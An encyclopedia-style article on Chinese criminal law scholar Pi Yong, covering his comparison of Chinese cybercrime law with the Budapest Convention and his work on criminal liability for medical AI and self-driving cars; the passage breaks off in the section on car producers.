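# Pi Yong: career and work on cybercrime, AI and Chinese criminal law

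## Education and university posts

Pi Yong (皮勇) is a Chinese scholar of criminal law and a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. Pi trained first as an electronic engineer, then took a doctorate in criminal law and spent almost two decades at Wuhan University, working mainly on cybercrime, meaning crimes against computer systems and data or crimes committed through networks. Pi later wrote about artificial intelligence and who is responsible for harm when a computer has made part of the decision. These writings include a 2021 article on doctors who use medical AI and a 2022 article on crashes of self-driving cars.

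### From electronics to criminal law

According to Tongji University's faculty record, Pi studied communications and electronic engineering at Wuhan University from September 1991 to July 1995, earning a bachelor's degree in engineering. Pi then completed a master of science in radio electronics at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, from 1995 to 1998, and returned to Wuhan for a doctorate in criminal law, from September 1998 to July 2001. The English version of the record calls the doctorate a "Jurum Doctor", but it is a research degree, unlike the American J.D., which is a professional qualification. The record lists no earlier degree in law.

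China made its first laws about computers in the same years. Pi (2011), in *New China Criminal Legislations in the Progress of Harmonization of Criminal Legislation*, dates both the arrival of the internet in China and the State Council's first regulation on the security of computer systems to 1994. In 1997 the legislature rewrote the criminal code and added the first offences against computer systems. Pi was an undergraduate in 1994 and a master's student in 1997, and turned to criminal law in 1998. Pi's reasons for moving from electronics to law are unknown, though the dates are consistent with the new offences having prompted the change.

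### Wuhan, 2001 to 2020

Pi worked at Wuhan University from July 2001, the month the doctorate ended, until December 2020. From July 2003 to June 2005, Pi did postdoctoral work at Renmin University of China in Beijing. The Wuhan job continued through these two years, so Pi seems to have held both positions at once. From September 2010 to October 2011, Pi was a visiting scholar at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg, a German centre for comparative criminal law.

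Pi's 2011 paper reflects the Freiburg stay in some ways. It is dated December of that year, two months after the visit ended, and Pi shared it with the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Budapest Convention (the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which China has not joined). The paper cites a German essay on comparative criminal law by Ulrich Sieber, then a director of the institute, and uses Germany as its example of a country that had ratified the Convention without carrying all of its rules into domestic law. Pi's interest in the subject predates the stay, as a 2003 article had already compared the Convention's rules on gathering evidence with Chinese ones.

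The earliest firm date for Pi's title of professor at Wuhan's School of Law is 2011, when Pi used it on the 2011 paper. Pi may well have been a professor by early 2009, because an undated paper under the same title describes the criminal code as it stood before that year's changes. However, the paper may have been posted some time after it was written, and Pi's title could have changed in between.

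Wuhan was a good place for this kind of work. Wuhan University Library's *网络法领域论著分析* (2021), a survey of publications on internet law, counted 3,786 articles in the main Chinese journal indexes and credited 198 to Wuhan, more than to any other institution. Criminal law was the second-largest category in the Chinese total, with 678 articles, well behind civil and commercial law with 1,566. The international indexes included only nine articles from Wuhan. The librarians also used citations and journal quality to select 23 Chinese articles published since 2019, including Pi's 2020 article on Chinese cybercrime legislation. Their separate list of ten Chinese books includes Pi's 2017 book on legislation against online terrorism. The library may have been more likely to notice its own professors, but most of the authors on both lists come from elsewhere, so the survey is reasonable evidence that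 Pi's work had readers in the field. Another book from the Wuhan years, *智慧社会环境下个人信息的刑法保护* (2018), by Pi and Wang, deals with the protection of personal information through criminal law.

### Tongji since the winter of 2020–21

Pi's job in Wuhan ended in December 2020. On 13 January 2021, Tongji's Shanghai International College of Intellectual Property posted the abstract of Pi's *On the Criminal Law Issues of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The accompanying author's profile describes Pi as a professor and doctoral supervisor at the college. It also lists Pi as a research fellow of Wuhan's Institute of Cyberspace Governance, so Pi kept a link with Wuhan after the job there ended. Pi's exact start date at Tongji is unclear.

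The new post did not prompt Pi to start writing about AI. Pi's article on medical AI appeared in the first issue of 2021 of *Science of Law*, the journal of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law. Academic journals usually take at least several months to print an article, so Pi must have written most or all of it while still in Wuhan.

Pi is a criminal lawyer in Tongji University's college of intellectual property. The university lists Pi's disciplines as law, intellectual property and the Juris Master, China's professional master's degree in law. The college has at least one other criminal lawyer, associate professor Xie Yan. According to a CV published by the university, Xie teaches the general principles of criminal law to undergraduates, an introduction to German criminal law, and a course in English on Chinese criminal law for foreign students.

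The only course the Tongji University timetable shows Pi teaching is *刑法分论* (the law of specific offences). It covers the crimes in the code one by one, with the elements a prosecutor has to prove for each. Matters common to all crimes, such as intent or attempt, belong to a course on general principles. Pi taught the course to postgraduates in the spring term of 2022, on Sundays in the fourth, fifth and sixth weeks. Xie teaches a course of the same name to Juris Master students, so Pi's class was probably for that degree too.

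No institution's page confirms when Pi first became a professor, or that Pi has held an advisory post or a role in a learned society, or received a research grant or a prize. The headings for social affiliations and research projects in Tongji's English record are empty.

### Some terms of Chinese criminal law

China has one criminal code, the Criminal Law. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, adopted it in 1979 and rewrote it in 1997. Since then the legislature has changed it mainly by numbered amendments, which insert new text into or between existing articles, so a single article can contain text from different years. One example is Article 285, which matters for Pi's work. Its first paragraph, from 1997, makes it a crime to break into computer systems in the fields of state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology. Amendment VII of 2009 added a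 second paragraph, on taking data from other computer systems or seizing control of them, and a third, on supplying programs or tools for intrusion or control. Breaking into a hospital's computers and copying its records was therefore outside Article 285 in 2005 but could fall within it in 2010.

Amendment IX followed in August 2015 and created a separate offence of assisting criminal activity on information networks. In *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化*, the legal scholar 邓 (Deng) describes this as the legislature's general response to the spread of online help for crime, after the narrower 2009 offence of supplying tools.

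The code often leaves open where crime begins. Article 286, on sabotaging computer systems, requires "serious" consequences but leaves the threshold unclear. Judicial interpretations settle much of this. These are binding documents in which the Supreme People's Court or the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the highest prosecution office, lays down how courts and prosecutors must apply a law. The two bodies issued one on computer offences that took effect on 1 September 2011. Besides defining terms, it set out two rules that are not apparent from the code alone. As Pi explained in the paper of that year, people who buy, pass on or help to sell stolen data, or control over hijacked computers, were now guilty under Article 312, an existing offence of concealing illegally acquired goods. Internet providers and advertising companies that knowingly gave cybercriminals technical or financial support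 became their accomplices.

Interpretations have also substituted for missing legislation. In 2011 the Criminal Procedure Law still had no rules on electronic evidence, so the police and courts relied on a few interpretations on other subjects, such as online gambling cases and evidence in death penalty cases.

The system does not always produce clear rules. Deng read the published first-instance judgments on the 2009 offence of supplying tools and the 2015 offence of assistance, and found that courts had no settled standard for when a helper "knows" about the crime, or for how much they must establish about the crime itself. In *Legislation on the New Types of Cybercrime and Its Application*, Pi (2019) defended the legislation on newer cybercrime offences as a legitimate response to a change in crime, but thought the criteria for applying it so unclear that courts seldom used it. Pi proposed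 better judicial rules to categorise and limit the "circumstances" that make an act criminal.

A subject of crime is a person or organisation that the law can hold guilty of an offence. It is usually a human being, but the Criminal Law also recognises crimes by a "unit", which means a company, institution or other organisation. A unit is liable only for offences where the code provides for it. In the undated paper, Pi pointed out that this covered only some of the conduct, including copyright infringement, for which the Budapest Convention requires companies to be liable. The term matters for AI because a machine that is not a subject of crime cannot be guilty of an offence. Pi holds that medical AI is not a subject of crime, so any guilt would have to lie with the people and companies around the machine.

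Few of those people mean any harm, so the charge against them is usually negligence. Article 15 of the Criminal Law recognises two forms of it. In the first, a person should have foreseen that an act might cause harm but carelessly failed to. In the second, the person foresaw the harm but wrongly trusted that it would not happen. In both cases the harm has to occur, and negligent conduct is a crime only where a provision of the code makes it one, as with causing death, serious injury or a traffic accident.

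The duty of care is the care that the law requires of someone in a given role, such as a surgeon or a driver. The role determines what the person should have foreseen and what they should have done about it. Breach of this duty is an element of negligence, so a surgeon who took all the care required of a surgeon is not negligent, even if the patient dies.

*论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任* treats the manufacturer and the driver separately when a driver-assistance system fails and causes an accident, such as hitting a pedestrian. It uses everything the investigation found to judge whether a technical defect existed and caused the crash, but it uses only the technology of the time before the accident to judge whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the defect and the crash. A manufacturer can therefore have sold a defective car without negligence. If the manufacturer was negligent, the article would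 allow a conviction for negligently causing death or serious injury, but not for the traffic accident offence, which it keeps for the driver.

The driver's case depends on whether the driver had a duty to take back control of the car and breached it. The article sets the limits of the driver's duty of care using the principle of reliance, under which someone who follows the rules may normally count on others to do the same. Greater trust in the system reduces what the driver has to watch for. Pi's articles on AI deal in large part with how far a doctor or a driver may trust a machine in this way, and what its producer owes in return.

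## Comparing Chinese cybercrime law with the European convention

Pi compared Chinese law with the Budapest Convention in two English papers, both on the Council of Europe's website. The longer one, which is undated, goes through the Convention article by article and compares it with Chinese law as it stood before 2009. The shorter one, from December 2011, covers the law after the 2009 amendment. The Convention suits this comparison because much of it lists what member countries must do. They must criminalize nine kinds of conduct, from breaking into computers to infringing copyright, and give investigators certain powers to collect electronic evidence.

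### A break-in at a private company

In 2005, breaking into a private furniture maker's server to copy its customer list was not in itself a crime under China's criminal code. Article 285 protected only systems in state affairs, defence and advanced science. In the undated paper, Pi read "computer system" broadly enough to include connected network equipment, but this reading widened the article's coverage only within those three fields. Article 286, on sabotage, did not apply either if the intruder deleted nothing and the server still worked. The customer list might have counted as a trade secret, which the code protects separately.

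Under the Convention, intentionally entering a computer system without the right to do so is an offence in itself, called illegal access, whether the system belongs to a state, a company or a private person. A member country may narrow the offence, for instance by requiring that the intruder got past security measures or meant to obtain data. The person who broke into the furniture maker's system would probably meet both conditions. Pi thought the Chinese offence was too narrow for a society that depended on computers, and pointed out that it left the systems of hospitals, air transport and public transport unprotected.

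The 2009 amendment closed most of this gap by adding a paragraph on taking data and seizing control. Copying the customer list or hijacking the server to send spam could now be a crime if the circumstances were serious. Outside the three protected fields, Chinese law still did not punish an intruder who got in and left without obtaining data or taking control, whereas the Convention makes the entry itself an offence.

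In the 2011 paper, Pi concluded that Chinese criminal law met most of the Convention's requirements and exceeded those of an EU framework decision on attacks against information systems. Pi did not list the Convention requirements that China still failed to meet. The undated paper is a better guide to them, if read with the 2009 amendment's changes in mind.

### Matches and gaps among the other offences

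Pi found that Chinese law matches the Convention fairly closely on sabotage, fraud and forgery. Article 286 punishes interference with a system's functions and the spreading of viruses, much as the Convention does. It is broader than the Convention in also covering physical damage to hardware, such as Pi's example of destroying a motherboard with an electromagnetic bomb. But it is narrower in protecting data only inside a computer system, so someone who wipes a backup disk kept in a drawer commits no offence under Article 286, however serious the loss. Pi argued that the law should protect data for its own sake.

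Fraud and forgery needed no new offences because the existing ones, like most in the code, do not specify a method. Pi noted that a person could now commit murder by interfering with a remote medical operation over the internet, and the ordinary law of murder would apply.

Pi found four larger gaps:

- **Interception.** China had no offence of intercepting data in transit. The nearest was Article 252, on opening or destroying other people's letters. A court might stretch "letter" to include an email, but hardly to include web browsing or the upload of a file.
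- **Misuse of devices.** The Convention punishes people who make, sell or obtain tools and passwords for cybercrime. Chinese law could reach some of them as accomplices. Pi recommended a separate offence of intentionally making passwords, access codes or similar data available without the right to do so.
- **Child pornography.** Chinese law treated it like any other pornography. One offence required a profit motive and another required serious circumstances. Pi wanted a separate offence with wider conditions and heavier penalties.
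- **Copyright.** Criminal infringement required a profit motive, so someone who gave away copies of a film online was not guilty, even if the owner lost a fortune. Pi recommended dropping the motive and using the scale of the infringement instead, measured for example by market value.

The 2009 offence of supplying tools for intrusion dealt with part of the second gap. It covers tools made specifically for intrusion, and other tools if the supplier knows that the buyer will use them for it. Deng argues that a tool made for intrusion is dangerous enough to judge by itself, but that the supplier of an ordinary tool should be guilty only if the prosecution proves both that the supplier knew of this use and that it was unlawful. The Convention goes further than the amendment, since it also covers passwords and, in some cases, mere possession.

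### Electronic evidence

Pi was more critical of the rules on collecting evidence. Chinese regulations required internet companies to keep records about all their users for 60 days. Access providers recorded when people were online, their user names, their network addresses and the telephone numbers they dialled. News sites and bulletin boards also had to keep what people published. The regulations set no time limit for companies that connected China to foreign networks, and Pi took this to mean that they had to keep their records for ever.

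The Convention instead lets the authorities order someone to preserve particular existing data relevant to a particular case for up to 90 days, and the order can be renewed. Pi thought this better for almost everyone involved. If the Chinese police learned of a fraud on the seventieth day, the records might be gone, and the police had no power to make the company keep them longer. The Chinese scheme also didn't cover data on a suspect's own computer. The duty to keep records placed a heavy burden on companies and gave them a lawful excuse to collect their users' personal information.

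The rules on seizure covered email but not other computer files, and left the internet company to carry it out. Pi feared that the company's staff might alter or lose the evidence, and wanted investigators to do the work themselves, with technical help if they needed it. Two statutes allowed the police and state security organs to use secret interception after "strict approval procedures", but only the authorities' internal rules set out when they could use it, who approved it and what a person could do about misuse. Pi wanted a public law on the real-time collection of data, both to make investigations more effective and to protect citizens from abuse.

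In 2011, Chinese law had no statutory rules on electronic evidence, so judges decided for themselves how much weight to give it. Pi observed that they were more likely to trust data from equipment that met a national or industry standard. Material from electronic surveillance was inadmissible, so the police could use an intercepted message only to find other evidence, such as a witness's statement. A draft amendment to the Criminal Procedure Law, which the legislature passed in 2012, recognised electronic evidence and regulated surveillance.

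Pi judged Chinese procedure more favorably in the 2011 paper than in the undated one, and new legislation explains only part of the difference. In the undated paper, Pi wrote that China had no production order for computer data, which is an order to hand data over. In 2011 Pi found the Chinese rules similar to the Convention's, because the Criminal Procedure Law and two other statutes oblige people to provide evidence when the authorities ask for it. The undated paper had already quoted this duty from the Criminal Procedure Law, so Pi must have changed the test for whether rules were similar. Pi's 2011 discussion of data retention compares rules by their function and cites Sieber, the director at Freiburg, for this approach. By that test, a general duty to provide evidence can count as a production order if it serves the same function. The test is reasonable but can hide differences in safeguards,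 and Pi added that Chinese procedure still needed a better balance between controlling crime and protecting civil rights.

### Terrorism and the newer offences

Pi's work on online terrorism adds prevention to the Convention's two main subjects, offences and procedure. In *网络恐怖活动犯罪及其整体法律对策* (online terrorist crime and an overall legal response), Pi argued that the law needs at least three parts. The first covers prevention and control, with measures for identifying online terrorist activity, intervening in it and containing it in an emergency. The other two, criminal procedure and the offences themselves, come from existing legislation on cybercrime and terrorism. The article describes Pi as a professor of law at Xinjiang University, probably a temporary or additional post during the Wuhan years.

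Judging by its title, Pi's 2017 book, *防控网络恐怖活动立法研究* (research on legislation to prevent and control online terrorist activity), probably develops the same idea of prevention and control. A preventive law of this kind raises the problem Pi had found in secret interception. Because the authorities act before anyone has committed a crime, the rules on who approves a measure, and on what evidence, matter even more.

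In 2020 Pi returned to the relation between Chinese and foreign law in *论中国网络空间犯罪立法的本土化与国际化* (on the localization and internationalization of China's cyberspace crime legislation), published in that year's first issue of *Comparative Law Research*. According to Wuhan University Library, a digest of university journals reprinted it within months. The title gives equal weight to local needs and international standards, whereas Pi's two English papers had mostly measured Chinese law against the European convention.

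Pi's 2019 article on the newer cybercrime offences shows why local needs might call for different laws. Much Chinese cybercrime is a chain of small contributions. One person registers accounts, another rents out a server and a third sends the messages, often without knowing the others or the eventual victim. The offences that the legislature added in 2015 punish some of these contributions separately. Lawyers had tried to explain such offences as preparation for a crime or as help with one, but Pi argued that neither explanation was consistent. Pi also distinguished them from "cumulative" offences, where many small acts add up to a large harm, as with pollution. In Pi's view, punishment was justified by the use of network techniques together with a minimum amount of harm, which the code expresses by requiring serious "circumstances".

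### Article 286-1 and the duties of internet companies

Article 286-1, also from 2015, applies to network service providers, the companies that run networks and websites. It punishes them for failing to perform security duties set by other laws and regulations, but only if they refuse a regulator's order to correct the failure. The refusal must also have a serious result, such as the mass spread of illegal information, a damaging leak of users' data or the loss of evidence in a criminal case.

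For example, a regulator might find that a video site has no system for removing illegal content and order it to set one up within a month. If the site complies, it has not committed this offence, however much illegal content it carried before. If it ignores the order and the content spreads widely, the company and the managers responsible can be guilty. Because the offence also covers lost evidence, it gives criminal force to the record-keeping duties that Pi had criticised as too heavy for providers and too loose on privacy.

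Courts have seldom used the article. In *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开* (2026), the legal scholar 程伊乔 (Cheng Yiqiao) reports that others call it a "zombie clause". Cheng blames its structure, because the article leaves the duties to be defined by other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which exist mainly to help regulators prevent risks. A breach of those laws may be a matter for a regulator without being serious enough for a criminal court. Cheng would sort the duties by their source. Some are ordinary offline duties applied to the internet, and some arise because a platform's own algorithms or rules have created or greatly increased a risk. Others are limited duties to help the authorities, which a platform owes because it alone controls an essential resource.

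In *网络服务提供者的刑法责任比较研究*, 王华伟 (Wang Huawei) instead proposed sorting the companies by the categories of German and EU law, which separate those that supply content, provide access to the network, cache data temporarily or store it for others. A company that carries traffic knows much less about it than one that publishes articles knows about its content, so it should be liable for less. Chinese record-keeping rules already made a simpler distinction, between access providers and information providers, but Wang found no clear equivalent in the rules on criminal liability.

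A more basic objection is that the state should not use criminal law to make companies do its policing. *积极义务、犯罪化与信息网络犯罪治理* (2024) accepts that imposing duties on providers is a rational policy, but argues that breaching one does not automatically deserve punishment and that criminal law should impose as few of these duties as possible. The order to correct partly meets this objection because it gives the company a warning and a chance to comply. It also gives the regulator much of the power to decide who becomes a criminal. Pi's later work on self-driving cars also relies on a continuing safety duty, which there falls on the producer.

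### Common rules or national ones

Pi argued for harmonising cybercrime laws because computers and networks work the same way everywhere, so countries face the same crimes. This argument is convincing for intrusion and viruses but less so for other offences. Pi's own comparison shows that Chinese pornography law protects social morals while the Convention's offence protects children, a difference that has nothing to do with computers. China created its newer offences in response to a local criminal industry that was hardly foreseeable at the time of the 2001 Convention.

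In *Book review*, De Hert and Bouchagiar (2020) take a middle position that fits this evidence better. They favour "optimal, rather than absolute" harmonisation, in which countries punish the same conduct as far as possible but allow for national differences. Pi's recommendations are mostly compatible with this, since nearly all add a missing protection and few would require China to give up a rule of its own.

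Cooperation between countries is a stronger argument for common offences. States often help with a foreign investigation only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. If the furniture maker had been German and the intruder Chinese, the gap in Article 285 could have blocked Chinese help in 2005. Pi cited police figures for 2010 showing that over 90 per cent of the sites used for fraud, phishing, pornography and gambling were hosted outside China, as were over 70 per cent of the control points for networks of hijacked computers. China had no cybercrime treaty with any country, but its police had helped more than 40 countries in over 700 cases between 2004 and 2010. Pi also claimed that China's isolation drew foreign criminals into the country and made it a base for attacks elsewhere, but gave no figures.

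Police powers are harder to harmonise than offences. The Convention's preamble calls for a balance between law enforcement and human rights, and refers to the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds only the Council of Europe's members. Wang also finds in *Global (re-)framing of cybercrime* that human rights instruments constrain how states define cybercrime in practice. A country that copied the Convention's powers of search and interception without human rights limits would have a very different system despite similar written rules. Pi's insistence on safeguards in the undated paper is therefore essential to the case for harmonisation.

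Pi's 2011 paper recommends a cybercrime treaty under the United Nations that is broader than the Budapest Convention, which Pi did not ask China to join. The new treaty would reflect conditions in the United States, Europe, China and Russia, and the Council of Europe would still be among the leaders. China's government later pursued a UN treaty too. Zhang and Creemers (2024), in *Towards a UN-Centric Cybercrime Treaty*, found that the government's main aim was to have such a treaty at all, and that its objections to particular rules in the Budapest Convention were secondary. China had taken no part in negotiating the Convention and saw its spread as a threat to the UN's central role. Many Chinese scholars nevertheless praise the Convention as legislation, and some credit it with influencing Chinese law. A country can bring its law into line with the Convention without joining, as India has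 done.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Qu's *Dilemmas and Dispute Resolution of Human Rights Guarantees* describes continuing disputes over how much conduct the convention should criminalize and how well it protects human rights. In China, a draft law on preventing and controlling cybercrime from January 2026 would put the police in charge, place duties on telecoms, financial and internet companies, and apply to foreign providers that serve users in China. The legislature had not enacted it by mid-February 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. Critics feared it would lead to more surveillance and censorship.

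## Medical AI and the doctor's duty of care

From about 2017, Chinese criminal lawyers argued over whether an AI system can be guilty of a crime. Interest grew quickly after July of that year, when the State Council, China's central government, published a national plan for AI. The question matters in medicine because, if software can be guilty, a fatal misdiagnosis by a hospital's AI system might be the system's own offence.

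### Can an AI system commit a crime?

Liu Xianquan, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, thinks a future AI system could bear criminal responsibility. In *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* (changes in criminal responsibility in the age of AI), Liu (2021) divides machines into three stages. Ordinary robots, such as cash machines, only follow their programs. Weak AI learns from data but has no will of its own. Strong AI, which did not exist when Liu wrote, would decide and act from its own consciousness and will. At each stage, people have less control over what the machines do. Liu holds that free will is the core of criminal responsibility, so responsibility should pass to the machine once it makes the decisions.

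Supporters of this view also point to companies, which are not alive but can still be guilty of crimes. They suggest punishing a machine by deleting its data, rewriting its program or destroying it. Liu Xianquan (2026) maintains this position in *人工智能迭代发展对财产犯罪刑事责任的影响* (on AI and property crime), arguing that AI is now in transition from weak to strong and that the law should gradually recognise strong AI as a responsible subject.

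Ye Liangfang of Zhejiang University rejects criminal responsibility for any AI, present or future. In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* (is AI a qualified subject of criminal responsibility?), Ye (2019) criticizes other opponents for describing the limits of today's machines when the claim is about strong AI. Ye argues instead that strong AI is impossible. Machines can do well at single tasks but lack common sense, nobody can give them consciousness, and they have no feelings. Since a machine can't enjoy a crime or suffer from a penalty, the threat of punishment can't deter it.

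Ye also responds to comparisons of AI with animals and companies. Medieval courts tried animals, including rats accused in 1522 of eating the barley around Autun, but Ye thinks reviving this practice would be a step backwards because rats do not learn from verdicts. Companies differ from AI because people make a company's decisions, and a fine on the company reaches its shareholders.

Ye's argument about ability is less convincing now that general-purpose systems work across many fields and do more than repeat what people already know. The argument about punishment is stronger, because a very capable machine might still be unable to suffer.

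Liu Yanhong of Southeast University thought much of the debate a waste of time. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (a critique of anti-intellectualism in legal research on AI), Liu (2019) accused colleagues of stretching the term "AI" and inventing problems. One of their favourite examples was a robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, but this was an ordinary industrial machine. Another was Sophia, the talking robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017, which Liu dismissed as a publicity stunt. Liu also considered the proposed punishments, such as deleting data and changing programs, meaningless because repair shops do these things every day as routine work. Liu did accept that AI raises some real questions about applying existing law, including how technology affects people's own duty of care.

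Another scholar, Liu Renwen, replied in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* (criminal risks of intelligent agents and who is responsible for them) that the dangers are real, citing fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. But Liu denies that a machine can be guilty. Liu argues that if a machine has seriously harmed people and is likely to do so again, the judicial authorities should consult experts and have the danger removed by technical means.

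Pi agrees with Ye and Liu Renwen, but for different reasons from Ye's, set out in a general article of 2018, *人工智能刑事法治的基本问题* (basic questions of criminal justice for AI). Pi argued that criminal responsibility requires the ability to recognise and control one's conduct in relation to the norms of human society. Supporters of machine guilt had argued that an AI meets the test if it can recognise and control what it does. In a passage that Liu Renwen quotes, Pi objected that wild and domestic animals can do this too, and nobody thinks them capable of crime. Pi would exclude animals and other non-human creations from criminal responsibility altogether.

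Pi returned to the question in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* (on the criminal responsibility of producers of self-driving cars), and likewise considers these cars incapable of crime. Pi (2022) wrote that people develop AI to use it, and would never let it form a free will beyond their control and compete with them for power. In Pi's view, it would make no sense to give AI legal status, wait for it to commit a "crime" and only then try to prevent the next one.

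Pi's case therefore depends less than Ye's on predictions about technology. But saying that people must not build a machine with free will does not settle how to treat one if somebody builds it anyway. An AI that understood social norms would also pass the test Pi applied to animals, so only the blanket rule against non-humans would exclude it. This dispute made no difference to the hospital software of 2021, because even Liu Xianquan treats weak AI as a tool and holds its developers and users responsible.

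### What the doctor has to do

Pi's 2021 article takes up the kind of question that Liu Yanhong considered real. Pi expects medical AI to improve diagnosis and treatment and to reduce medical risks, but thinks it has inherent limits and can't fully replace doctors. In Pi's view, it is also not an independent subject of medical acts, so a diagnosis that a doctor adopts from it is legally the doctor's.

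The doctor's first duty is to explain. Patients have a right to informed consent, which means agreeing to treatment after learning what it involves. AI complicates this because doctors often can't say how a system reached its result. Pi wants the law to set reasonable limits on what doctors must explain. Pi also wants to reform how patients get medical information, so that their consent doesn't depend on an explanation the doctor can't give.

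Lin Yongtao, a doctoral researcher in Cologne, has since proposed limits of this kind. In *医疗人工智能、医疗决策与医疗说明义务* (medical AI, medical decisions and the duty to explain), Lin (2025) takes German and EU law as a model. Under this proposal, patients should learn the logic and consequences of a decision that a system makes entirely by itself, but basic information is enough if a doctor still decides. Lin would also adjust the explanation to the system's risk class as a medical device.

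This is workable only if the doctor actually makes the decision. A doctor who approves every result without reading it has in effect left the decision to the machine, and the patient then has a good claim to the fuller explanation.

The second duty is the duty of care. Pi argues that the doctor must verify the system's advice on diagnosis and treatment and supervise the system while it runs, with the care expected of a "rational physician". But Pi says the standard should differ from the one for ordinary instruments, because doctors find the risks of medical AI hard to foresee and avoid.

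A doctor can usually trust a thermometer that the hospital has tested and maintained, and a faulty one tends to be wrong in a regular way. The doctor still has to interpret the thermometer's reading, whereas a diagnostic system supplies the interpretation itself. It may read a thousand scans correctly and fail on the next for a reason no one in the hospital can see. These differences are a reason to demand more checking from the doctor than with a thermometer, but also to blame the doctor less for an error that checking would not have revealed.

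*人机协作的法律形态及过失认定* (the legal form of human–machine collaboration and the finding of negligence) argues that AI doesn't need a separate standard as long as it only assists, since its legal position is then essentially that of a traditional medical device. On this view, doctors must look at the other evidence about the patient and do all the diagnostic work they would have done without AI. Courts can apply this rule more easily than Pi's, because judges already know what careful doctors did before these systems existed, but it doesn't cover new tasks, such as noticing that a system is running badly.

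### A missed tumour

Suppose a patient with a persistent cough has a chest scan. A diagnostic system marks it as clear, and the radiologist, who has forty more scans to read, accepts the result without opening the images. Ten months later the patient dies of lung cancer. Other doctors review the first scan and find the tumour.

The radiologist plainly failed to meet Pi's standard, which requires verification, by accepting the system's result without checking it. Supervision might also have mattered, for instance if the system had received only half of the images and the radiologist could have noticed. Failing to explain the system to the patient would be a separate fault, but it did not cause the tumour to be missed.

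Whether the radiologist committed a crime is a harder question. The obvious charge is medical accident under Article 335 of the Criminal Law, which applies to medical personnel whose serious irresponsibility causes a patient's death or serious harm to a patient's health. It carries up to three years in prison.

The radiologist counts as medical personnel, and the patient has died. "Serious irresponsibility" requires more than an ordinary mistake. Never opening the images would probably qualify, especially if the tumour was large and obvious. If the hospital had told its radiologists to rely on the system so that they could clear a backlog, the radiologist would seem less at fault and the managers more so.

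If the radiologist instead studied the images carefully and missed a faint shadow that most colleagues would also have missed, there was probably no breach of duty, because a rational physician could have made the same error. Pi's later article on cars supports this result, since Pi states there that negligence requires the ability to take the necessary care as well as the duty to take it.

The prosecution must also prove that the error caused the death. If the cancer was already incurable at the first scan, finding it would not have saved the patient, and a conviction would be hard to justify however careless the radiologist was. So Article 335 could well apply to a doctor who ignored an obvious and treatable tumour, but it would not cover many other missed diagnoses.

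An operation by a robot raises the same issue. Liu Renwen imagines an AI surgeon that makes a mechanical error while replacing a hip. The human doctor isn't supervising and can't take over, so the operation ends early and the patient needs another. Liu Renwen would hold the doctor guilty of a negligent crime. The doctor has failed to supervise, but a second hip operation may not amount to the serious harm that Article 335 requires. If the patient has no lasting injury, compensation seems more likely than prison.

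Article 335 does not cover the company that made the diagnostic system, because its engineers are not medical personnel. They could still be guilty of another negligent offence. If careless design and careless use together caused the harm, Liu Xianquan would hold the developer and the user each responsible for their own negligence. If the harm came from a limit of the technology that neither could have foreseen, Liu would treat it as an accident and convict no one.

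Yu Chong of the China University of Political Science and Law argues in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* (assessing AI in criminal law from the perspective of criminal compliance) that companies should manage the risks of their data and algorithms before anyone is hurt, and should make the algorithms explainable. Explainable algorithms would also help the radiologist, because a system that marks the area of the lung it examined and shows the basis for its result is much easier to check than one that only reports "clear".

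### The cost of checking every result

Speed is one of the main attractions of a diagnostic system. Liu Xianquan describes a contest in August 2017 between radiologists from a top-grade Chinese hospital and "Alpha Doctor", a system that looked for rectal cancer on magnetic resonance images. The system was slightly more accurate than the doctors and far faster. If radiologists had a duty to read every scan as closely as before, they would lose most of the time saved and keep only the benefit of a second opinion.

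That benefit can be large, since a person and a machine may miss different tumours. But checking can also do harm. If the system is right more often than the doctor, some of the doctor's changes will replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A doctor who fears prosecution might also order extra tests on healthy patients just to prove that they checked.

Pi recognises that doctors face a dilemma, and argues that China should build institutions that help medical AI to develop and deal with the special difficulty it creates for the duty of care. This proposal is sensible, because a regulator or manufacturer can test software on 50,000 scans, which a single radiologist can't, and could then tell hospitals which results need a close second reading. But it doesn't address how courts should treat the radiologist in the meantime.

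*人机协作的法律形态及过失认定* proposes a more definite rule, under which the doctor's duty changes as the technology improves. It would let AI lead once a system is clearly and comprehensively better than human doctors and has proved suitable for clinical use. Doctors should then normally carry out its decisions, departing from them only for good reasons and after a careful procedure. If they see an obvious error or a major risk, they should consult other experts before making the final decision.

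Under this rule, the radiologist who accepted a wrong "clear" would usually be innocent, unless something obvious should have raised doubts. The rule fits poorly with Pi's demand that doctors verify the advice they receive, but it doesn't require treating the machine as a subject of crime. A duty to verify was reasonable for the systems of 2021, but it becomes harder to defend for any task where a system has proved more reliable than the person checking it. If doctors may then rely on the system, patients will depend much more on the company that makes and updates it.

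## Self-driving cars and the producer's criminal liability

In 2022 Pi turned from doctors to the makers of self-driving cars. Pi argued in *Comparative Law Research* that China's existing offences don't fit anyone well when a car kills someone while driving itself, and that the legislature should create a new offence for the producer. Two research grants supported the article, a cybersecurity grant from the National Social Science Fund and one from an Education Ministry programme on the safe development of AI.

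The article covers levels 3 to 5 of the scale that China adopted as a national standard in August 2021. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but can signal the person in the driver's seat to take over. A level 4 car deals with emergencies by itself, though only in certain areas, and a level 5 car can do so on any road. Cars at levels 1 and 2 only assist a human driver, so Pi leaves them to the ordinary law.

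### Why the existing offences fit badly

Some Chinese scholars wanted to handle self-driving car crashes through compensation and compulsory insurance, not criminal law. Pi disagreed, arguing that damages alone would not make producers work hard enough on safety and that the public would not accept foreseeable deaths in return for convenience. He also argued that the car itself cannot be guilty, comparing even a level 5 car to a well-bred horse kept for transport.

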